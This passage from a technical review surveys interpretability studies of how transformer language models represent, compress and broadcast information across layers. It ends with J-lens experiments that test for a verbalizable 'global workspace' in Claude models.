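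The logits can be a sum of separate contributions even if components compete earlier in the network over what later heads and MLPs read. Measuring direct contributions would miss this, because it credits whichever component writes to a logit, even if another component supplied the information. In Gao and Gao's experiment, the layers that contain most of the readers directly added only 0.14 to the margin. But when Gao and Gao changed the class of one example sentence, 20 readers carried about 60% of the resulting change in the answer, much of it through later heads and MLPs.

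Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied earlier steps in the computation of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features that researchers can label, and used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. They then tested the graphs by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

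For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed two paths from "Dallas" that supported the answer "Austin", one through "Texas" and one direct. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the two-step path had a strong influence despite the direct one.

In a medical example, the model had to suggest a question for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active together with features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it proposed asking about loss of appetite, which fits the other diagnosis. The other diagnosis had therefore remained available inside the model even when preeclampsia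 determined the answer.

### Overriding a default response

The clearest case of one representation inhibiting another concerns questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

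Interventions supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model invent a sport, and suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. The same circuit may explain some of the model's false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write. Known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it refuse to answer.

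This passes part of the rivalry test, since strengthening "known answer" weakens "can't answer" before the output. The evidence for inhibition in the other direction is weaker, because activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The researchers also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activations, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

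The switch between answering and refusing isn't clearly all-or-none either. On a similar question about a lesser-known researcher, increasing the known-answer activation progressively increased its effect. In the Batkin example, features for sports still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the stronger refusal pathway "outvoted" them, as Lindsey and colleagues put it. So in the same circuit, one set of features inhibits another, and competing contributions are also added together, with the larger one determining the output.

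Gao and Gao found another default that the model can override, this time through attention. When no label in the prompt has appeared twice, the reader heads attend mainly to the first token, an attention sink, and copy no useful label. One head gave that token 91% of its attention. A direction in the residual stream indicates that some label has repeated. When they added this direction to the residual stream, that head's attention to the sink fell to 37% and the right label became more probable.

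Within each reader, this is competition in the mechanical sense, because weight that leaves the sink must go to other tokens. The signal also reaches many heads, so it is a modest form of broadcast. When the researchers removed it from the queries of 20 readers but left it everywhere else, the improvement in the margin shrank from 0.58 to 0.43, so most of the effect came through other routes. Doubling the signal raised the improvement to 0.90, which shows that the response was again graded. The experiment tested the signal's reach within only one kind of task.

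### Why a head attends where it does

If selection happens mainly inside attention heads, it matters what determines their attention scores. Two recent methods break a score into parts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) separates the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components, and finds that scores are high when query and key features align within them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the position the head might attend to.

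In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several such feature pairs often contribute to one attention score. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" with a feature for "the token after Mary". Another independently matches features for the names of aunts and uncles. An attention score is therefore a sum of contributions, like a logit, and the softmax then makes positions compete for attention weight. Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains the scores but doesn't automatically identify which other positions kept a head from attending elsewhere.

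In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John" also free attention weight for "Mary". Competition between the names is part of this mechanism, but not of the later subtraction by the suppressing heads.

Opposed heads can also work without competing. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses "concordance" heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads, which attend to it when the colour doesn't. Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Both groups were responding to the same evidence in opposite ways, so the result doesn't show that one suppressed the other. A better test of rivalry would be to strengthen one group alone,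 leave the colour features unchanged, and measure the other group's attention.

### Sharp switches between stable outputs

None of these circuits shows a clear jump as evidence gradually changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did find jumps when they blended the internal vectors of two prompts. In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". If A and B are the vectors at the last position after the first layer, they replaced A with

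A + α(B − A)

and increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps. After each replacement they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final vector had moved from its original value.

For prompts with different likely continuations, the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly and barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in whether they ended with "mist" or "dust", it changed almost steadily. The switch was sharper in larger models and later in training, while in randomly initialised models the output changed almost steadily. Several model families behaved similarly, with Gemma as an exception. The researchers measured the vector before the unembedding, so the final softmax can't be the cause.

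The whole output vector changes abruptly, which is better evidence for an all-or-none process than a change in the top token. But the test used vectors from the first layer, which probably still carry much information about the current word. The later layers may be distinguishing between two words rather than selecting which of several thoughts will control the answer. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the test after the seventh layer of a 28-layer model, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

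The experiment also can't test rivalry, because the formula removes A at the same rate as it adds B. Testing whether B displaces A would require keeping A at full strength while increasing B, then checking whether later components respond less to A. A sharp change in one output vector doesn't show that the winning content reaches many parts of the model, either.

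## Measurements of compression and spread across depth

Circuit studies trace a few pieces of information through a model on particular prompts. Other studies measure the whole residual stream at each layer to see how many directions its vectors occupy and how evenly they spread across them. If one layer were a bottleneck, its vectors might look compressed. Several studies report such compression in the middle layers, but others find that these layers are the most complex in the network.

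### How features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store many features in a short vector and then recover them. The input x lists the strength of each feature. The network computes h = Wx, which has fewer numbers than x, and reconstructs the input as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

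When the network had two dimensions for five features, the number it stored depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

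Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, and other pairs are 144° apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, reading the vector along the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The four unwanted readings are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a small negative b removes the positive ones, so the network can recover a single feature almost perfectly.

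Two features active at once can cause a serious error. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 in exactly the direction of feature 2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same vector, so no later component could distinguish the two cases. Two or more features are active together on only 2.3% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, but on 81% when each is active 50% of the time.

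How much a vector can hold therefore depends on how many features are active at once. In a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, two features with random directions would typically overlap by about 0.014. Interference from 50 active features would be about 10% of one feature's full strength, and interference from 1,000 would be about 44%. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, but interference still grows with the number of active features.

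Superposition can also cause real competition between features. The toy networks often stored two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. If the features have strengths a and b, the vector is a − b, so only the stronger one can be read. The same was true of the pair of opposed MLP neurons in the circuit studies, but in that case both features remained in the residual stream. In the toy networks, the vector holds only the difference, so features of equal strength cancel out.

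This rivalry is local, however. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension gets 1, one in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and one in a pentagon gets 2/5. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features tended to form small groups in perpendicular parts of the space, so each interfered with only a few others. That would give a model many separate contests between particular features, with no shared store that all of them compete to enter. The researchers stress that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

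### Coordinates that stand out

The transformer architecture doesn't favour any particular coordinates of the residual stream. Every component reads and writes through a learned matrix, so we could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get a model that behaves identically. Features should therefore point in arbitrary directions and spread over many coordinates, which would make a reserved store harder to find than if it occupied particular coordinates.

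In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a trained model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. It was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after they rotated the vectors at random, so the extreme values belonged to particular coordinates.

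When the researchers trained new models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. Changing layer normalisation to treat all directions alike did not remove the extreme values, and numerical rounding didn't explain them either. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. In support, McClendon and colleagues cite a later experiment in which other researchers replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual extreme values.

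### Entropy falls in the middle layers

The best-known evidence for a bottleneck at a certain depth comes from a measure called matrix entropy. To compute it, researchers stack the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix. They find the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. If the shares are p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy is

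H = −Σ p_j log2 p_j

Eight equal shares give 3 bits, while a single direction with all the length gives 0.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, a state-space model, had a flatter profile. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a dip. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting a sequence in order creates an "information bottleneck" at mid-depth.

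The depth of the dip varies between models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a high-low-high profile for Qwen3-4B, with a peak at layer 28 of 36. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy dropped sharply after the first layer, then rose to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

Skean and colleagues tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the final layer on nearly every task, by 2 to 16 points on average. This is evidence against reading the dip as a loss of much of the text's content, which should make the middle layers' vectors less useful. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard noise and keep what matters, but entropy can also be low without any loss of content.

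### One long vector is enough to lower the entropy

Suppose a text has a first token and 100 other tokens, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another and to the first. The entropy then depends on the first token's length:

- Length 1: 101 equal shares, so the entropy is log2(101) = 6.66 bits.
- Length 1,000: one share of 0.9999 and 100 shares of 0.000001, so the entropy is 0.002 bits.

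The other 100 vectors are identical in both cases. By this measure the text has collapsed into a single direction, although every token still has all of its content. The first vector's size doesn't keep the model from using the others, because layer normalisation rescales each position separately.

Real models come close to the second case. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at every layer of six models on about 7,500 maths problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token developed a massive activation. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 across models.

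They also proved that the fall is unavoidable. Let M be the squared length of the first vector, R the total squared length of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first vector's direction. The largest direction then accounts for at least

p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total. As M grows, this approaches one and the entropy approaches zero, whatever the other vectors contain. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the limit that this formula places on entropy almost exactly matched the measured values.

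The researchers confirmed the cause by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations developed in several stages, and the researchers had to block all of them to eliminate the drop in entropy. Gemma 7B instead reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors while the first token's stays long. In the last layers of most models, the other tokens' vectors grow until the lengths are similar again, which raises the entropy.

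This account also explains why Skean and colleagues saw the dip mainly in the residual stream after each layer's output was added, and much less in the outputs themselves, because a massive activation stays in the stream for many layers but is absent from most layers' outputs.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that models work in three phases. The early layers mix information between positions, the middle layers compress it, and the last 15% or so refine it to predict the next token. The middle phase may well involve less mixing, because many heads there use the first token as an attention sink. But less mixing doesn't mean that positions compete for limited storage. The theorem describes only the shape of the matrix and doesn't imply that the model discards anything.

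### Intrinsic dimension rises in the middle layers

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curved line drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number specifies a position along it. Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. Finding twice as many neighbours of a point means searching twice as far along a line, but only 1.41 times as far on a plane and 1.035 times as far in 20 dimensions. The ratio of the larger search distance to the smaller one therefore indicates the dimension.

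Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied this method to five models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran samples of 10,000 short texts through the models and compared the vectors at the last token. The estimates were in the tens. They began to peak at layer 6 or 7 in four models and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23. Most models had a second, smaller peak near the end.

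The peak seems to depend on processing meaningful language. It shrank greatly when the words were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak. Around the peak, simple classifiers became worse at identifying a sentence's length or words, and reached their best or nearly best accuracy on grammar and meaning. Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict text better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these layers complete the first full linguistic analysis of the input, but leave establishing a causal link to future work.

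Later studies found similar profiles. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak on texts of 100 words. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a maximum intrinsic dimension of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, which is 1% to 3% of the number of dimensions in their vectors.

Intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than the number of dimensions the data takes up, so such a small share doesn't show that the channel is narrow. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of a helix, a one-dimensional curve that takes up three dimensions. Sparse features can create a similar gap. If only about 20 of a model's many thousands of features can vary around any given text, the local dimension is about 20, even if the full collection of texts uses every direction in the stream.

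The estimates also depend on the choice of texts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but the order reversed when they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word. Vectors for the same word tend to cluster, so the estimate reflects how one word varies with context if the sample has more examples of each word than the number of neighbours the method uses, and how words differ from one another otherwise. With 10,000 examples and 128 neighbours, the estimate begins to reflect differences between words at about 78 different words.

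This doesn't easily explain the mid-layer peak, since Cheng and colleagues used the same texts at every layer. But same-word clusters become looser in late layers, so an estimate there may partly measure something else. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, arguing from theory and experiments that the usual estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. The peak is a reproducible change in the geometry, but its height is poor evidence of how much information a layer holds.

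### Why the same layer can look compressed and rich

Llama 3 8B appears in both sets of studies, and its matrix entropy is close to zero in layers where its intrinsic dimension peaks. The results are compatible because they describe different vectors. Matrix entropy is computed from all the tokens within one text, including the first. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts, so their sample did not include the first token's massive activation.

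*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a third profile, based on vectors at the same position in 262,144 texts. In Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy of these vectors increased with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It was higher in deeper layers, with no dip in the middle. The paper interprets the levelling off as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, which would limit capacity at each position. Entropy may also level off because distant tokens add little that the model needs.

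| Measure | Vectors or activity compared | Models | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix entropy | All tokens of one text | Pythia, Llama 3 8B and others | Low |
| Intrinsic dimension | Last tokens of 10,000 texts | Five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters | High |
| Entropy at one position | One position in 262,144 texts | Llama 3.2-1B | Between early and late layers |
| Synergy | Output sizes of pairs of heads | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 | High |

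### The "synergistic core"

The last row of the table comes from a study of how attention heads combine information. When two sources both carry information about a third quantity, a method called partial information decomposition divides it into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either of two sources, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, knowing whether two coin tosses match requires seeing both results.

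In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models write 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. They recorded the length of every head's output vector at each token. They then used an extension of the method to measure how well the activity of each pair of heads at one token predicted the pair's activity at the next, and how much of this information was redundant or synergistic at both times. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, heads in the middle layers ranked highest for synergy relative to redundancy. The expert subnetworks of DeepSeek V2 Lite followed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

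The researchers compare this to a synergistic core in the human brain, which includes regions that neuroscientists associate with a global workspace. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a small maths model, training the most synergistic half gave the best results. The choice of heads made no significant difference when the model learned from worked examples instead.

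These experiments suggest that the middle layers are important, at least in maths. The random heads came from all depths, so the experiments don't isolate synergy as the reason. A better control would use less synergistic heads from the same layers. The scores are also ranks within each model, so they show which layers are most synergistic, but not how much synergy there is.

The link to a workspace is weaker still. The length of a head's output doesn't reveal its content, so a head that copies "France" and then "Italy" may show no change. The study left out MLPs and did not measure the residual stream. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that decomposing the information across all heads at once is intractable, which is why the method works with pairs. Synergy in a pair means that the two heads together carry information that neither carries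 alone, which doesn't show that anything competed to enter a store. Broadcast could even lower a head's score, because many heads responding to the same content would carry redundant information.

### What the measurements can't detect

A striking pattern in a model's vectors may not affect how the model works, as the experiments on outlier coordinates showed. A model may also not use grammatical information that a classifier can read from one of its layers. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose ablating layers and limiting their dimensions to test whether the peak matters.

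Inferring that contents were kept out is even harder. Skean and colleagues found that repeating tokens in the prompt lowered entropy in the middle layers, as one would expect if the model merely represented similar words similarly. Failing to read a content from a layer doesn't prove exclusion either. Around the peak, classifiers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments got worse at identifying which words a sentence contained, but they improved again in later layers. The information had either remained in a form the classifiers couldn't read or come back from earlier positions. Showing exclusion would require testing whether contents compete with each other, which none of these measurements does.

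A real workspace could also be too small to affect these profiles. Suppose a text's vectors spread evenly over 64 directions, which gives an entropy of 6 bits. If a workspace took up 1% of the total squared length, spread evenly over 20 further directions, the entropy would rise only to 6.06 bits.

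## The 2026 workspace experiments on Claude

Researchers need some idea of what a workspace contains to find one too small to show up in measurements of the whole residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its criterion from research on people, where being able to put something into words is a standard sign of conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say particular words. They then tested whether these directions also carry hidden steps of reasoning, have limited capacity and reach many components. They repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They give layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up.

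### How the Jacobian lens works

A change to the residual stream vector at position t after layer l passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries part of it to later positions. If the change is small, the resulting change in the final vector at position t′ is roughly proportional to it. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t describes this relationship. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the final vector per unit of change in component j of the earlier vector.

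A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general habits with the peculiarities of that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

For example, a direction might raise the logit of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lower it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the method ignores it. A direction that raises the logit by 0.5 in nearly every context has an average effect of 0.5. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stop one layer short of the top, because including the last layer can add noise.)

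Multiplying J_l by the unembedding matrix W_U turns effects on the final vector into effects on logits. Each row of W_U J_l belongs to one vocabulary token. It is the direction at layer l that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to say that token now or later. These rows are the J-lens vectors. To read an activation h_l, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

where norm is the model's final normalisation, and look at the tokens with the highest scores.

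An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, which assumes that J_l changes nothing. It works well near the top but gives mostly noise in lower layers. The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer by predicting the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps leading to it. On a question whose hidden steps were "color" and then "Mars", the J-lens found both before the answer, "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on. On such two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for a hidden step disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

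### A format inside the residual stream

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together can usually reproduce any vector in the stream. The J-space therefore can't be defined as everything they span. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the vectors of the form

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k

where each v_i is a J-lens vector, no weight a_i is negative, and k is small, usually no more than 25.

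Three arrows drawn 120° apart on a sheet of paper illustrate the difference. Positive combinations of up to two arrows can reach every point on the sheet. With only one arrow at a time, the reachable points form three rays, and most of the sheet lies outside them. A vector between two rays still splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point on a ray, and a remainder.

The J-space is thus a format for information in the residual stream. It has no layer, neurons or coordinates of its own, unlike a store that reserves 100 of the stream's dimensions. A concept "enters" the J-space when the model writes it in this format, while the same coordinates also carry the rest of the model's information.

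### A small part of a concept controls what the model reports

In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens reading. The researchers then exchanged "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the residual stream. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for these words. Multiplying h by the pseudoinverse of V gives two coordinates c, one for each word. If c′ is the same pair in reverse order, the edited vector is

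h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

The edit swaps the coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, for example from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5, and leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. After this edit was made at every position, the model said it had thought of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts this with a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it.

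The J-lens selects directions by their effect on output, so these directions would be expected to have some control over what the model says. A harder test is whether the same concept, represented outside the J-space, controls output equally well. To obtain concept vectors without the lens, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

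The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping it put the target among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 88% for swapping pure J-lens vectors and 5% for swapping the rest of the concept vector.

The researchers scaled all these edits to the same size. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling made it stronger, relative to the remainder, than it is in normal processing. But a further control supports their conclusion. They repeated the remainder swap while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values, which kept later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. The remainder's effect fell to zero, so the little influence it had on the answer came through the J-space.

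A concept can also be reportable without being the next thing the model will say. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to them while it read the message. The model named lightning when its reply reached the point of naming the thought, and the word did not appear earlier. The same procedure worked for most of the concepts they tried.

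### Swapping hidden steps of reasoning

The J-lens can find steps that the model uses but never writes, although its construction doesn't guarantee that it will. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in J-lens readings from the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6".

The same edit also works on words the model plans to write later. For a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the model had "fight" in its J-space before it began the second line, which it ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

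On 50 questions with one hidden step, swapping that step changed the answer to match in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of "8", both kinds should take effect at the same depth.

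Gurnee and colleagues again compared the J-space with the rest of the stream. For each hidden step, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the other steps. The J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping this component gave the new answer on 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping raw J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder gave the new answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed. Reasoning therefore depended somewhat more than verbal report on information outside the J-space, but most of that information acted through the J-space.

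Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a sequence of hidden steps. The first result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens ranking around layer 71. The next, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Patching gave the same order. Replacing 21 with another value changed the answer when the researchers did it around layer 71, but not when they did it much earlier or later. For 42, the corresponding depth was around layer 79.

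In Sonnet 4.5, the same replacement number had different effects at different steps. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70 (63 + 7). Later components were therefore calculating with the number they received. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

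Swapping a concept in the J-space changes some tasks that depend on it but not others, which suggests that not all information has to go through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

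"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks. A concept can therefore be in the J-space even when the model does a task using the same information from elsewhere.

Information about line length enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. To continue a text with regular line breaks, the model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. Across 11 passages, number tokens were almost absent from the J-space readings while it did so, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer, in one case from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

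The language of a passage and the length of a line can both determine the output without passing through the J-space, so the J-space is not the only route to the output.

To see which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word among the ten likeliest next tokens, so as not to delete the answer itself. On ordinary text, this changed the model's predictions much less than it changed its answers to two-step questions. The results on 14 tasks varied widely:

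| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even across the widest band of layers | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging grammar |
| Score well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation, sonnets |
| Much smaller with written reasoning than without | School maths (GSM8K), tested both ways |

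Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract without the J-space but needs it for flexible reasoning. The maths result fits this conclusion well, because the model no longer has to keep steps in the residual stream once it has written them down.

But the division between tasks has another possible explanation. Most of the tasks that the ablation didn't impair give the model something to choose from, such as options, labels or a passage, while those it did impair require the model to produce the content itself. Many trivia questions need only one recalled fact, which the researchers elsewhere count as automatic. The ablation also spared only likely next tokens, so it could have removed words the model was preparing to write soon after. The Spanish experiment is better evidence for selective use, because it changed a single concept and compared tasks that all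 depend on it.

The representation of a concept can also have different effects at different depths. In another experiment, 63 sentences implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at layers 38–54 barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but made it name France about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the direction at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The earlier representation seems to help the model avoid the word, and the later one seems to prepare it to say the word.

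### How much fits, and what pushes it out

The researchers counted the active J-lens directions in each activation by adding directions to an approximation of it until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the network, then rose and levelled off at a median of about 25. Beyond what random directions could explain, these directions accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

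Most other features lie outside the J-space. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a large set of features. After excluding features that mainly trigger the next token, they found that only about 15% of the remaining features at the peak layer lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Features that did not line up often handled bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

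Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because related words appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", for example, its J-space already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To estimate how many distinct ideas fit, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any layer from 38 to 92. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present at a time, however long the list became, and only one or two were present in a single layer. With words from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, with many related J-lens directions active together.

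The workspace's contents also changed abruptly. When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readings after just one colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, words stayed present long after the model had read them, so they did not simply fade with time.

Rankings exaggerate this apparent rivalry. A top-25 list always has 25 places, so when colour words enter it, some animals must drop out even if their directions are as strong as before. To show that colour words displace animals, researchers would need to measure the strength of the animal directions, and preferably their effect on later layers.

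An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing interference. The model copied a sentence while thinking about two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both could be present at the same token. If one was in the top ten, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that took the two readings from separate prompts. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the computed answer were present together in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. The ten-place limit applied to both pairs, so it is unlikely to explain the difference on its own.

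Combining the tasks interfered only modestly with the calculation, because the model mostly handled the two at different tokens. The computed answer still ranked in the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when calculation was the only task. Rivalry therefore seems to depend on what the contents are used for, since two ideas can coexist but a calculation largely excludes other content from the tokens it occupies. None of the experiments measured whether strengthening one content reduced another's influence on later processing, so the test of rivalry is only partly met.

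### One content, many readers

The evidence for wide reach is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. If each kind of question used its own representation of the country, one edit should not have changed all three answers.

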